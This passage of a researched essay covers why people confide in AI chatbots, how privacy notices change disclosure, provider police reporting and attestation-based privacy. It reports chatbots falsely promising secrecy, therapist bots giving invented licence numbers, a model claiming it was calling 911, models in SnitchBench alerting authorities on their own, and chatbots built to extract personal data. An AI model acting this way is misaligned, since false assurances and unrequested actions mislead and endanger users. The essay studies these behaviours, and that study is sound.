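| Job and education | 25.1% | 12 |
| Mental state, personality, mood | 11.6% | 25 |
| Physical health | 3.9% | 75 |
| Sexual and dating activities | 1.7% | 170 |
| Mental health | 1.4% | 200 |
| Criminal records | 0.4% | 780 |

Health chats follow the same pattern. About 21% of the 179,057 conversations in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) contained health information, much of it about diet, exercise and sleep. Only 5.5% of conversations in Brazil, and 3.2% to 3.4% in India, Nigeria and Pakistan, carried a high or extreme privacy risk. Users seem broadly aware of what they share. In a survey of 422 people that *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises, respondents said they often told chatbots about work and education and rarely about criminal records,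 which matches the order of frequency in the logs.

The timing of these messages is some evidence against trust as the main cause. If users tested an assistant with small things and confided more as trust grew, personal messages should cluster late in their histories. But half of Zaman and Garimella's donors revealed something personal within the first 14% of their messages, and the first half of a history contained, on average, 52% of the personal messages. These figures count a job title and a crime equally, however, so users may have saved their worst secrets for later.

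Karnam and colleagues found that between 60% and 70% of their participants revealed something personal in a typical month of 2023, and that the share later passed 90%. They suggest that trust may have deepened. But the same people were also using ChatGPT for more purposes, and someone who starts asking about her health will mention her health whether or not she trusts OpenAI. More than half of the conversations about job searches and drafting emails contained personal data because those tasks need it.

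ChatGPT had also begun to ask users for more information. The share of conversations in which users took up one of its suggestions or answered its follow-up questions rose from about 11% to almost 50% after the release of GPT-4o. About 60% of those conversations contained personal data, compared with about 40% of those where users declined. Part of this difference comes from the definition, since giving ChatGPT a detail it requested counts as taking up a suggestion. Even so, a good follow-up question may lead a user to reveal a secret without any change in trust or risk.

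Chat logs cannot establish why people confess. They contain what people typed but not the secrets they considered typing and withheld, and a test of T > R needs both. They also don't show whether the user had anyone else to ask. Donated histories lack any chats that the donor deleted beforehand. And as Mireshghallah and colleagues point out, nobody can tell from WildChat whether a user thought she was talking to the tool, the model, the company or the researchers, so even clear evidence of trust in a log would not show whom or what she trusted.

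### "It's a fair game"

Interviews can reveal people's motives if they remember them and are willing to share them. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, interviewed 19 people in the summer of 2023, most of whom used ChatGPT at least once a week. Each brought at least three real conversations and drew a diagram of what they thought happened to their messages after they sent them.

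All of them shared more when they thought the chatbot could help, which supports including ability in the model. A few trusted OpenAI because they thought it would not sell their data. But eight described trading privacy for usefulness. One of these, who relied on ChatGPT for his daily work, said, "There is a price for getting the benefits of using this application", and called the trade fair. Nine were resigned, reasoning that social media companies and governments already had their data, so one more copy would change little. Resignation is a kind of low perceived risk, but it comes from low expectations of everybody and involves no trust.

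Fifteen of the 19 interviewees removed names, gave false details or kept their questions general, and five avoided some tasks altogether. One gave the wrong college when she asked for career advice. People who take such precautions see a risk and try to reduce it themselves, so an accurate notice could help them.

The diagrams drawn by the 19 ChatGPT users whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed suggest that they were managing the wrong risks. Eight thought ChatGPT looked up answers on the internet or in a database, and four treated it as more or less magic. Several believed that the company used their messages only to judge whether an answer was good, so they could not see how a postcode they had typed might turn up in a reply to somebody else. Only three raised this danger before the interviewers explained it, and 14 did not know they could opt out of training. Nineteen people cannot represent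 all users, and the company's settings have changed since. But as Zhang and colleagues argue, an exchange is hardly fair when one side does not know what it is giving up.

### Trust, judgement or nobody else to tell

Users most often say they confide in a machine because no person is judging them. A participant in *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a field study of health coaching, felt comfortable telling a computer things because it "is not an actual person". In *A Conditional Companion* (2026), which reports interviews with people who have mental health disorders, one participant raised sexual anxiety with a language model after struggling to mention it to a therapist or doctor. These accounts and the 2014 experiment make the absence of judgment by another person the best-supported reason people tell a machine things they would not tell a person.

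This explanation fits shame better than fear of punishment. A man embarrassed about a rash is right to think that he can avoid embarrassment by typing. But the nurse fears her licensing board more than anyone's opinion, and the board could still obtain her words even though nobody was listening when she typed them. If she feels safe anyway, she has probably assumed that nobody will read them later either. A notice could correct that mistake, but facts about the assistant's good character would not.

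Other people confide in machines because they have nobody else, or nobody at that hour. The adolescents in *Navigating self-injury in a digital world* mentioned round-the-clock availability, and one found AI more personable than 988, the American crisis line. But another turned to AI with small things they "can't bother" other people with. That adolescent had people to tell but wanted to spare them, which is closer to avoiding judgment than to being alone.

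Most of Shi and colleagues' participants chose the AI even though a human listener was available immediately and for free, so a lack of alternatives cannot be the whole explanation. But the human was a stranger. In the opening survey of the 28-day study, where the human was not described as a stranger, more participants preferred to discuss personal matters with a human. Many people who choose an AI over a stranger might still prefer a good friend.

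Trust is less likely to be the reason for a person's first confession to a machine than for later ones. Lalot and Bertram's study found a link between trust and willingness to disclose, but trust could come before or after disclosure. People may confide because they already trust the machine, or they may report more trust after confiding without harm.

### An experiment to separate them

No experiment has yet varied all three causes at once, and one that did would need people with real secrets. Researchers could recruit adults who have broken a rule at work and have each privately tick their offences on a checklist of common ones, then seal it in an envelope. Everyone would then discuss their working life with the same assistant. At the end, the researchers would open the envelopes and count how many of the ticked offences each person had told the assistant about.

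Three things would vary at random and independently, which makes eight groups:

- Half the participants would read true evidence of the assistant's accuracy and the provider's good record with chats. The others would read a neutral text of the same length.
- Half would learn that a researcher was following the conversation live, and in their case one would be. All participants would know that researchers would read the transcripts later under the same rules of confidentiality, so only the live listener would differ.
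- Half could switch at any moment to a trained human counsellor, free of charge.

Before typing anything, participants would rate their trust and the risk they perceived, as Mayer and colleagues recommend. Because each comparison uses all participants, roughly 200 people would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the 2014 effect on fear (about 0.4). The same chance of detecting an effect half that size would require about 800.

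If the evidence of a good record increased confessions most, a notice should begin with the trustee's ability and integrity. If the live listener reduced confessions most, the notice should begin with who can read the chat later, because users would otherwise judge their privacy by whether anyone else is in the room. If many participants told their secrets to the counsellor, the most useful addition to the notice might be the telephone number of a confidential service.

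## Whether stating the limits of confidentiality changes what people confess

Even a carefully chosen notice can fail, because the nurse may click past it or be so frightened by it that she tells nobody, not even the confidential service whose number it gives. Doctors and survey researchers worried about this long before chatbots existed and have run experiments on it.

### Assurances from doctors and survey researchers

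In *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information*, Ford and colleagues (1997) played 562 pupils at three California high schools a recording of a doctor's appointment. They randomly assigned each pupil to a version in which the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions, or did not mention it. The pupils then answered an anonymous questionnaire about how they would behave with that doctor.

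| What the doctor said about confidentiality | Would see this doctor again |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% |
| A promise with exceptions | 62% |
| A complete promise | 72% |

The result was ten points lower when the doctor admitted to exceptions than when the doctor promised complete confidentiality. But doctors cannot honestly promise complete confidentiality if the law requires them to report some things, so it is fairer to compare the qualified promise with saying nothing about confidentiality. The result was nine points higher with the qualified promise than with silence, although with groups of this size the difference could still be due to chance.

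In the same trial, 46.5% of pupils who heard either promise of confidentiality were willing to discuss sex, drugs or their mental health with the doctor, compared with 39% when the doctor said nothing about confidentiality. This gain is less certain than the gain in return visits, because it was statistically significant in the researchers' regression but would not be in a plain comparison of the two percentages. The pupils were also imagining an appointment, so they weren't risking any secret of their own.

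The trial by Ford and colleagues supports telling people about the limits of confidentiality, but only alongside a promise of confidentiality. OpenAI makes no such promise, so a truthful notice for ChatGPT would be closer to a warning, which the trial did not test.

*Confidentiality assurances and response* (Singer, Von Thurn and Miller, 1995) combined the results of earlier survey experiments to see whether stronger assurances of confidentiality made people more likely to respond. In general they did not, although assurances produced a small but statistically significant improvement when the questions were sensitive.

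Some experiments found that assurances of confidentiality made people less willing to answer. One plausible explanation is that a promise of secrecy makes a harmless questionnaire seem dangerous, while someone asked about drug use has already thought of the danger and finds the promise reassuring. If so, a provider should show its confidentiality statement in sensitive conversations and leave it out of routine ones, such as a chat about spreadsheets.

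### A cartoon devil and a sense of control

People sometimes confess as much or more when the danger is greater. *Strangers on a Plane* (John, Acquisti and Loewenstein, 2011) asked 200 Carnegie Mellon students whether they had done 15 embarrassing or illegal things, such as trying cocaine or peeking at somebody's email. All of them answered the same questions on a laptop, but the researchers varied the web page's design. One version had the university's crest and a formal title, and another had a cartoon devil and the title "How BAD Are U???" in red.

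Students admitted to 28% of the acts on the devil page, 17% on the formal page and 21% on a plain one. Yet 30 other students who saw both the devil page and the formal page rated the devil page as much less secure. This is hard to explain with the ABI model, since people told more to the site that seemed to deserve less trust. John and colleagues think the jokey design stopped people from thinking about privacy at all.

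An experiment with 769 people tested this explanation. Before the survey, half the participants sorted emails into ordinary spam and phishing (messages that try to steal passwords), which made them think about privacy. The other half sorted pictures of fish. In the fish group, the unprofessional page again drew more admissions, 33% against 29%. In the phishing group, the design made no difference. The privacy reminder did not detectably reduce admissions overall, so the experiment is better evidence that a notice could counteract a misleading design than that it would make people admit less.

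A chat window is also fairly informal, and a friendly greeting may have some of the effect of the devil logo in John and colleagues' survey, which led people to admit more. A sober sentence about who can read the chat might cancel that effect. But John and colleagues warn that thinking about privacy does not necessarily lead people to reveal or withhold the right things. Such a sentence would make someone who was already too cautious even more cautious.

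Notices that list privacy settings carry the opposite risk. Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, in *Misplaced Confidences*, recruited 132 students to answer questions for profiles on a new campus website. They told one group that the site would publish every profile, and the other that it would publish a random half. The second group faced less exposure but had less control over whether their answers appeared, and answered 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% in the first group.

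In another experiment by Brandimarte and colleagues, students answered questions about stealing, lying and drugs. Some had to tick a box before the researchers could publish their answers, and all of them did. The researchers also asked one group for permission to publish their sex, age and country of birth, which would make them much easier to identify, and everyone in that group agreed. The researchers argue that people who control the release of information pay too little attention to what others do with it.

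Assistants give users a good deal of this kind of control through settings for training, memory and temporary chats. None of these settings prevents a court from demanding a chat that OpenAI still holds. A notice that began with the settings could therefore encourage a user to confess without making the confession much safer.

### What notices do to trust

Chatbot experiments suggest that a general disclaimer has little effect on trust. In *AI talking science* (2026), Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues describe two experiments in Germany with preregistered hypotheses. In the first, 508 adults read a conversation between a user and a chatbot about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half first saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its information might be poor.

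The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy participants found ChatAI or how much they believed its answers. Their existing attitude to chatbots mattered much more (an effect size of 0.55, against 0.07 for the disclaimer). When checked, 55% of participants did not remember what the study had told them about ChatAI's sources. But the disclaimer had no significant effect on the others either, so inattention does not fully explain the result. Greussing and colleagues suggest that the disclaimer may have been too generic.

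Participants typed nothing, and the disclaimer was about the quality of information, not privacy. The disclaimer most resembles the sentence in the nurse's draft notice saying that ChatGPT can be wrong about drugs and doses. That sentence might be more effective if it named a specific danger, such as that a dose safe for most patients can harm someone with failing kidneys.

In the second experiment, with 1,059 adults, the researchers attributed the same information either to ChatAI or to a human scientist. Participants rated the scientist as more trustworthy (5.64 out of 7, compared with 5.11 for ChatAI). Presenting the source as an AI therefore reduced trust in it somewhat, at least on a scientific question.

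Reminding users that they are talking to an AI, as New York requires every three hours, would not necessarily make them confess less. If people fear judgement less when they think no human is listening, as in the SimSensei experiment, a reminder that ChatGPT is a machine could make a shameful secret easier to type, even while lowering trust in its answers. Neither experiment tested a reminder on people who already knew they were using a chatbot, so it might also have no effect.

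A chatbot's statements about its memory have clearer effects on users' comfort. Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, had 127 Americans talk to a chatbot on two days, once about loneliness and once about hobbies. The chatbot told half of them that it was a friendly stranger that would not remember the conversation, and told the others that it was a companion that would.

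People were about 0.7 points more comfortable with the stranger on a seven-point scale when loneliness came first, but this difference disappeared when hobbies came first. They also wrote somewhat more to the stranger (an average of 84 words against 71), but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers counted the words without reading the messages, so it is unknown whether the extra words contained any secrets.

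The "stranger" was also misleading, because the researchers' computers kept every message. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and had ordinary research reasons for it. Still, the experiment shows how easily a sentence about what the chatbot remembers can reassure people without changing what its operator stores.

### What users understand

In a survey of 300 American ChatGPT users, *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) found that 82% already considered their chats sensitive. Most users instead need to learn how providers handle the chats, which a general warning that "your privacy matters" would not explain.

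Better placement can help people find their options. Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, watched ten computer science students use an imitation of ChatGPT to summarise emails, search contracts and draft messages. The researchers had filled the documents with personal details. In the first session, nobody looked for the settings on training and memory. In the second, a panel with shortcuts to both settings opened beside the chat whenever a student tried to send certain personal details. Eight students noticed the settings and five used at least one.

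Students who found a setting did not always understand it. One said she would opt out of training, but decided to keep sharing after reading ChatGPT's own description of the option. Another turned off memory and was surprised when the chatbot forgot earlier messages in the same conversation. The same student also opted out of training and then stopped removing personal details, saying of the provider, "they promise not to train on your data. I trust them for that". He is only one person, but he behaved as Brandimarte and colleagues would expect.

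Users may also forget what a notice taught them. In a second paper on the panel, *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), Hadi Nezhad and colleagues point out that earlier studies of such tools looked mainly at short-term awareness, so they questioned students at least a week before the sessions and again at least a week after. A provider should test its notice with a similar delay, because the nurse may confess months after reading it.

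### What people type

The panel also changed the students' behaviour. Without it, eight of the ten showed no sign of thinking about privacy. With it, nine tried to send details that it flagged. Three of them disguised every flagged item, five disguised some and one sent everything unchanged. All the students used the version without the panel first, so practice may account for part of the change. The secrets in the documents were also not their own.

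The panel could detect details such as names, addresses and telephone numbers, but not health or financial details. Only one student looked for details it had missed, such as a bank account number. Others noticed or suspected unflagged details and left them in. This is a serious weakness for the nurse. "I have been taking sedatives from my ward" contains nothing on the panel's list, so she would see no warning and might assume that the sentence was safe.

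In *Disclose with Care*, Li, Xiao and Li (2026) tested a similar idea on people's own experiences. A chatbot interviewed 188 Americans about using AI in job interviews, including any use they had hidden. Afterwards, one group could edit the transcript freely before submitting it. A second could edit it too, but software highlighted identifying details and suggested vaguer wording. A third could not edit it.

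| | Free editing | Editing with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Change in identifying details | +2.6% | −41.2% |
| Participants who removed any | 22.6% | 71.2% |

Average answer quality did not differ significantly among the three groups, so people could remove a school's name or a date without making their stories less useful. The groups also reported feeling similarly in control of their privacy, although one had protected itself much better than the others. A provider that tested its notice only by asking users how safe they felt would miss this improvement.

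Participants did not seem very worried about the researchers, since everyone in both editing groups gave Li and colleagues permission to keep the unedited transcripts too. Editing after the conversation works only if nobody has received the original, so ChatGPT users would have to see the suggestions before sending each message.

An assistant can also undermine its own confidentiality notice by prompting users to disclose more. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) tested chatbots that researchers had built to extract personal details, and found that these chatbots significantly increased disclosure. It also found a considerable gap between people's awareness of the risks and what they revealed. Ordinary assistants are not built to extract personal details, but a user who understands the notice may still answer their follow-up questions.

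None of these chatbot experiments told people truthfully who might read a confession and then counted what they confessed. The fear that an honest notice would stop users from confessing is reasonable, but most of the evidence for it is about doctors and questionnaires.

### When silence does harm

If a notice does reduce confessions, whether that is good depends on who stops confessing. The nurse who takes sedatives might be wise not to type that into an account in her own name. But if the notice deters the nurse who gave a double dose, it would protect her while putting her patient at risk, because she may not find out that someone should check on the patient.

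A small calculation shows how one notice can help the first nurse and fail the second. Let B be the value of the help, H the harm if the confession reaches the wrong people, and p the chance that it does. Confiding is worthwhile when

B > pH

The user doesn't know p, so she acts on a guess. In the invented figures below, the true value of p is 5%. B includes the benefit to the patient.

| | Stolen sedatives | Double dose |
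|---|---|---|
| Value of help (B) | 2 | 10 |
| Harm if it gets out (H) | 100 | 20 |
| Expected harm if she guesses 1% | 1 | 0.2 |
| Expected harm if she guesses 5% | 5 | 1 |
| Expected harm if she guesses 60% | 60 | 12 |

Without a notice, both nurses might guess 1% and confess. An accurate notice would stop only the first from confessing, while an alarming one that led them to guess 60% would stop both. Confessions fall from two to one and then to none, but only the first drop does any good. A provider that only counted confessions could not tell which drop was useful.

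Notices written in the usual legal style make it nearly impossible for readers to guess accurately how often a provider shares data. "We may share your data with the authorities" is true whether a provider does so for one user in ten or one in ten million. A nervous reader will probably assume the higher rate and a confident reader the lower one. Stating the actual rate would help both, if the provider knew it and was willing to publish it.

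The notice could also suggest a safer way to ask. The second nurse can ask what twice the usual dose does to a patient with failing kidneys without saying that she gave it. Li and colleagues' results suggest that people will accept such changes when software proposes the wording. This protects her only partly, because the chat remains attached to her account, and a lawyer who obtained it could guess why she asked. She might also leave out a detail that the answer depended on. Even so, a vaguer question is often better than a full confession or silence.

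### How the three views would settle it

People who would apply trust theory to the assistant want users' trust to match what it deserves. They might have ChatGPT itself give the warning when the conversation first approaches a secret, which fits the evidence on timing, and explain what it can still help with. But a warning in a kind tone may reassure the nurse more than its content justifies. The ABI model also leaves out the patient, since it covers only what the trustor risks and whom she trusts.

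On the company view, the provider should bear the consequences of lost confessions. If an honest notice drives users away, OpenAI can keep chats for less time or narrow its reasons for releasing them, and then publish a less frightening notice. This gives providers a good incentive if users read the notice and care enough to leave. But it does little for a nurse who needs an answer tonight, and a provider might find it easier to make the notice less visible.

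Supporters of confidentiality rules would not let a provider keep quiet about the limits for fear of deterring people, since *Canterbury* rejected that excuse from a surgeon. They would also try to reduce p. If a provider had a real duty of confidentiality, its notice could become the qualified promise that Ford and colleagues tested, which seems to encourage people more than not mentioning confidentiality does. This is the best of the three answers because it makes confiding safer instead of only describing the danger. But a man considering hurting his wife might still say nothing once he learns that threats are an exception, and then nobody could talk him out of it or warn her.

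### A trial that counts help as well as secrets

A trial of notices has to measure what happens to people who keep quiet. Researchers could recruit adults who are worried about something they have not told anyone, and give them an assistant to use for a month. Each would first seal a written record of the worry, as in the proposed experiment on why people confess, and then randomly receive one of four versions:

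- a link to the privacy policy, as now
- a plain notice before the first message
- the same notice when the conversation turns sensitive, before the message leaves the user's device
- that later notice with a suggested safer wording and the number of a confidential service

A fifth group could receive a real promise of confidentiality with stated exceptions, if a provider agreed to be bound by it. That would show whether a qualified promise like the doctor's also works when a company makes it.

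The researchers would ask separately about trust in the assistant and trust in the provider, and test a week later whether participants knew who could read their chats. They would count the confessions and the identifying details in them. At the end of the month, they would ask whether each person had got help with the worry from anyone, and independent experts would judge whether the help was adequate. Leaks would be too rare to count in a month, so the researchers would have to estimate the risk of a leak from the identifying details and the provider's own records of who had read or received chats.

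The consent form is a practical problem because it also acts as a privacy notice, which is why John and colleagues left consent forms out of their experiments. A month-long trial with real secrets could hardly omit one, but the form could describe the researchers' access identically to everyone, and participants could be told only at the end that the trial compared notices. The form would probably still make all participants more cautious than ordinary users.

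A trial would need about 680 people in each of the four groups, or roughly 2,700 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a change as large as the one in Ford and colleagues' trial, from 39% to 46.5%. If the plain notice reduced confessions but not the share of people who got help, providers would have little excuse for withholding it. If fewer people got help, the fourth version would show whether a telephone number and a better-worded question were enough to make up the loss.

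## Whether an assistant's promises about privacy can be true and checked

A notice that every reader understands can still be false. The nurse's ward manager can decide whether to keep a promise to stay quiet about the sedatives, but Claude does not control what Anthropic does with the nurse's words and may know little about it.

An assistant can make promises about the few things it controls. With memory on, it could promise not to mention the sedatives in a later chat, although the model that replaces it might not keep that promise. On everything else, it can only describe the provider's rules, as a bank clerk describes the bank's. The description may come from training text older than the current policy, from instructions the provider adds to each chat, or from a web search. It may also be right for one product and wrong for another. If the hospital builds a staff assistant on OpenAI's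 model, ChatGPT's storage periods don't determine what the hospital keeps.

### What assistants reply when users ask

According to 404 Media's *New study reveals the manipulative dark patterns of AI chatbots*, one of Meta's chatbots invited gossip from researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American non-profit, with the words "your secret's safe with me". When the researchers asked whether it promised not to tell, it replied, "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul." Meta received that message along with the rest of the chat.

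The exchange comes from CDT's *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (2026), by Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria. They list 37 manipulative patterns and call this one "Just Between You and Us", according to *How AI chatbots manipulate you and undermine your privacy*, which summarises the report. They caution that their examples show how a pattern can appear and are not reproducible results, and that a pattern may emerge from the model's behaviour without anyone at the company intending it. So the test shows that a chatbot can make a false promise of secrecy, but not how often this happens.

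Finding out how often an assistant makes false promises about privacy would take many conversations, with the question worded differently each time. If 300 of them produced no false promise, the true rate would probably be below 1% (3 divided by the number of conversations gives this upper limit, with 95% confidence). Even at a rate of 1%, the assistant would mislead 10,000 people if a million asked.

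Chatbots that play therapists make a more serious claim, because they claim a duty of confidentiality that real therapists have. Character.AI's therapist character was not the only one to promise secrecy. The Consumer Federation of America complained to the Federal Trade Commission that therapist characters on both Character.AI's and Meta's platforms asserted confidentiality while the companies' terms denied it. In 2025, 404 Media found chatbots on Instagram that claimed to be licensed therapists and gave invented licence numbers, which a user with a complaint could not take to any licensing board. Senators demanded an explanation from Meta, according to a later 404 Media story listed in The Log Out Report, a privacy newsletter.

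A user might be able to hold the company to such a promise. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about refunds for bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. By the same reasoning, Meta is responsible for the statement "won't tell a soul." But the passenger could point to a fare difference of about 650 Canadian dollars, while a user whose secret got out would first have to prove that the company had released it.

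Many assistants give an impression of confidentiality without promising anything. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) contrasts chatbots that feel private with fine print that reserves broad rights for the company. A vague answer to a direct question can leave that impression in place. In *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?* (2025), Aaronson and Moreno asked chatbots about their developers' practices and pressed for details and examples. The chatbots offered few specifics, though two gave details about inclusiveness.

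Aaronson and Moreno returned to the subject in "AI Accomplices?", which the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published on 23 November 2026. The paper examines how Anthropic, Baidu and Meta approach violent content, including what they publish on their websites. Brinsa (2026) discusses it alongside Anthropic's reports to the police in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*. Brinsa complains that Anthropic does not explain who decides to make a report, how quickly, or at what threshold, and adds that "Claude doesn't know either". This is unsurprising, since a model can hardly describe a procedure its developer has not written down where the model could learn it. Training Claude to answer more fully would not help until Anthropic publishes the procedure.

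Assistants can also claim abilities they lack. The Stochastic Parrot's *The Emergency Protocol* (2026) describes a test in which 23 models each faced three emergencies three times. When told that someone was at the door, one model replied that it was calling 911, which it could not do. A user who believed the reply might have waited for help that nobody had called. This is weak evidence about assistants in general, because it is one model's reply, reported by a machine-run site.

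Whether "I can't report you" is true depends on the tools an assistant has. In an ordinary chat, Claude cannot contact the police, though Anthropic's staff can. SnitchBench, a test from 2025, gives a model evidence of wrongdoing and a way to send email, then checks whether it tries to alert government agencies or the press. Dubach's *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out* quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who ran the test on several models and concluded that "they pretty much all will". Dubach also points out that much of the outrage over such behaviour ignored the special conditions it required. The models Willison tested are also now old. Even so, an assistant that manages the nurse's email cannot honestly give her the same answer as one that can only reply in a chat.

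### Reports to the police

On a Friday in August 2026, a man told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as his target. Anthropic told the San Francisco police the following Tuesday and banned his account. He told The San Francisco Standard, whose reporting Brinsa summarises, that he had been joking. By 4 September the police had not arrested or charged him.

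In the second case, a woman in Florida told Claude on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the county sheriff's office. The next night she said she had a new gun. According to the arrest report described by Constantin (2026), in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and a review team read them and reported them to the police. Deputies arrested her, and on 30 September prosecutors charged her with making a written threat, a felony. The sheriff says she told investigators that she used AI like a "diary". Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, infers that she did not know Anthropic's employees could read her messages.

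In its best-known decision, however, OpenAI chose not to alert the police about Jesse Van Rootselaar before the Tumbler Ridge shootings, although employees had considered doing so, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Chatbots fail teens planning violence, study finds* (2026). The family of a girl who was gravely injured is suing OpenAI for not notifying the police (Taipei Times, 2026), and in April 2026 Altman apologised to the community.

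On 28 April, a few days after the apology, OpenAI described its criteria for reporting users to the police. It notifies them when a conversation indicates an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others, even if the user has not specified a target, a method and a time. Trained staff review what the software flags. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) also describes a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil. The farmer's lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI supplied his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

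| Case | What the user seems to have believed | What the policy allowed | What the provider did |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Claude would take it as a joke | Release to prevent serious harm | Told the police nearly four days later |
| Florida | The chat was like a diary | Release to prevent serious harm | Told the police within days |
| Tumbler Ridge | Not known | Release to protect the public | Banned the account and told nobody |
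| Brazil | Not known | Release to protect the public | Sent the user's side of the chat to the FBI |

In all four cases, the policy would also have allowed the opposite decision. The woman in Florida could have read the clause about serious harm and still thought it did not apply to someone venting at five in the morning. A better notice would give her the threshold and explain that software, and then a person, would judge each message without asking her what she meant.

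The Brazilian lawyer's objection raises a point that none of the policies settles. If the nurse wrote "I could kill my manager" in answer to a question about her stress, the sentence would look worse without the question. A provider could commit to releasing the surrounding exchange whenever it releases a message.

### The case for reporting

A good human confidant would not keep every secret either. If the nurse told her friend she was planning an attack, most people would want the friend to call somebody. On a social network, other users may see a threat and report it, but they can't see a conversation with an assistant. ISD's *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026), a study of extremism, describes how people can test ideas and share grievances in private, sustained, one-to-one conversations with chatbots. The provider may be the only other party able to notice a threat made there.

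Prosecutors are pressing companies to use that position. On 3 December 2026, after the Tumbler Ridge shooting and suicides in Florida and Texas, a coalition of state and local prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others, urging stronger safeguards against people using chatbots to plan gun violence (AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026)). Nobody can know whether a call from OpenAI would have prevented the shooting. The New Republic's *AI Chatbots Are Unleashing Violence Among Kids* describes earlier behaviour that, in retrospect, warned of violence, and a report from OpenAI might have led the police to take those signs more seriously.

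These are strong reasons for some reporting, and they rule out an honest promise of complete secrecy. But reporting has a drawback that arrests don't show, because a provider has to read many harmless people's chats to find a few dangerous ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of a provider's 500 million users are planning an attack. The provider's software flags 90% of them and 0.01% of everyone else. Reviewers then report 80% of the dangerous users they see and 0.5% of the harmless ones.

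| | Planning an attack | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | about 500 million |
| Users whose chats a person reads | 90 | 50,000 |
| Users the provider reports | 72 | 250 |

The police would receive 322 reports, of which about 22% would be correct. Reviewers would read the chats of roughly 155 people for each report. Without this review, the provider would report 50,000 harmless users to the police instead of 250, so human review protects users from false accusations even though it invades their privacy. A user is more likely to have a stranger read her chat and do nothing than to be reported, so a notice should mention reviewers before it mentions the police.

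A provider could still promise to report threats of violence and nothing else, as under a *Tarasoff* rule. The nurse could then mention the sedatives without fearing a voluntary report, if the nurse could be sure that the provider would keep its word.

### Keeping the conversation on the user's device

Users cannot at present be sure that an assistant's promises about privacy are true. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), an interview study of people who confide in chatbots, found that however much users know, their ability to protect themselves depends on the tools a company offers. They get no guarantee about what happens to their data afterwards.

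The simplest guarantee is not to send the words at all. Developers publish some models as files that anyone can run on a laptop, and some phones have small models built in. The nurse could switch off her internet connection and ask her question. If the assistant still answers, she knows the answer did not depend on a server.

She does not yet know whether the words will stay on the laptop. The app could save them and send them when she reconnects, or an automatic backup could copy them. Someone with technical skill can check for this by recording what the laptop transmits over the following days, or by reading the app's code if the developer has published it. These checks don't protect her from her husband, who borrows the laptop, or from the police if they seize it, as FBI agents seized Heppner's documents from his home.

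A model small enough to run on a laptop is also usually less capable than the best models on a provider's servers. For the nurse who gave a double dose, a wrong answer about a patient with failing kidneys could do more harm than a leak. If a user discussed a planned attack only with a model on his own machine, nobody could report it. Since anyone can already download such models, reporting by the big providers will mostly catch people who did not try to hide.

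### Proving what a server is running

Confidential computing is meant to give a large model on a distant server some of the privacy of a small one running at home. It relies on a processor that can seal off part of its memory and encrypt everything there, so that even the server's operators cannot read it by ordinary means. Before sending anything, the user's device uses remote attestation to check that the sealed area exists and which program is running in it.

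If the nurse's assistant used this method, her device and the server would go through these steps:

1. When the manufacturer makes the processor, it puts a secret signing key inside. It also publishes a certificate with which anyone can check signatures made by that key.
2. The provider loads the assistant's program into the sealed area. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the program, h, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters a single line of code.
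3. The program creates a pair of encryption keys. It keeps the private one in the sealed area and makes the public one, k, available.
4. The nurse's phone sends the server a random number, n, that it has never used before.
5. The processor signs the fingerprint, the random number and the public key together and returns the result, Sign(h, n, k).
6. The phone checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. It checks that n is the number it just sent, so that nobody can replay an old answer, and that h is on a public list of programs that outsiders can inspect.
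7. If every check succeeds, the phone encrypts her message with k. Only the program in the sealed area can decrypt it.

Apple has used a system of this kind since 2024 for iPhone requests that need more computing power than the phone has. Apple publishes the server software for researchers to inspect, and the phone sends data only to servers whose fingerprints are in a public log. The ordinary chats that Anthropic's reviewers read did not have this protection.

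A successful check proves that a genuine processor is running the program with fingerprint h, and that the message went to that program. It does not prove that the program keeps the message private, because a program that copies every chat to a log for reviewers can also pass the check. Independent people therefore have to read the source code, build the program from it and confirm that the result has the same fingerprint. The nurse would depend on these people as she now depends on the provider, except that there could be many of them and any one could report a problem.

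The method also assumes that the processor keeps its key secret. In 2025 academics demonstrated an attack, TEE.fail, that lets someone with physical access to a server extract such keys with equipment costing under $1,000. With a stolen key, an attacker can forge the signature in step 5. This matters more here than in most uses of the technology because the nurse wants protection from a party that may own the building where the server stands. Using the assistant through a web page adds another weakness, because the provider supplies the code that carries out the checks and could send her a version that skips them.

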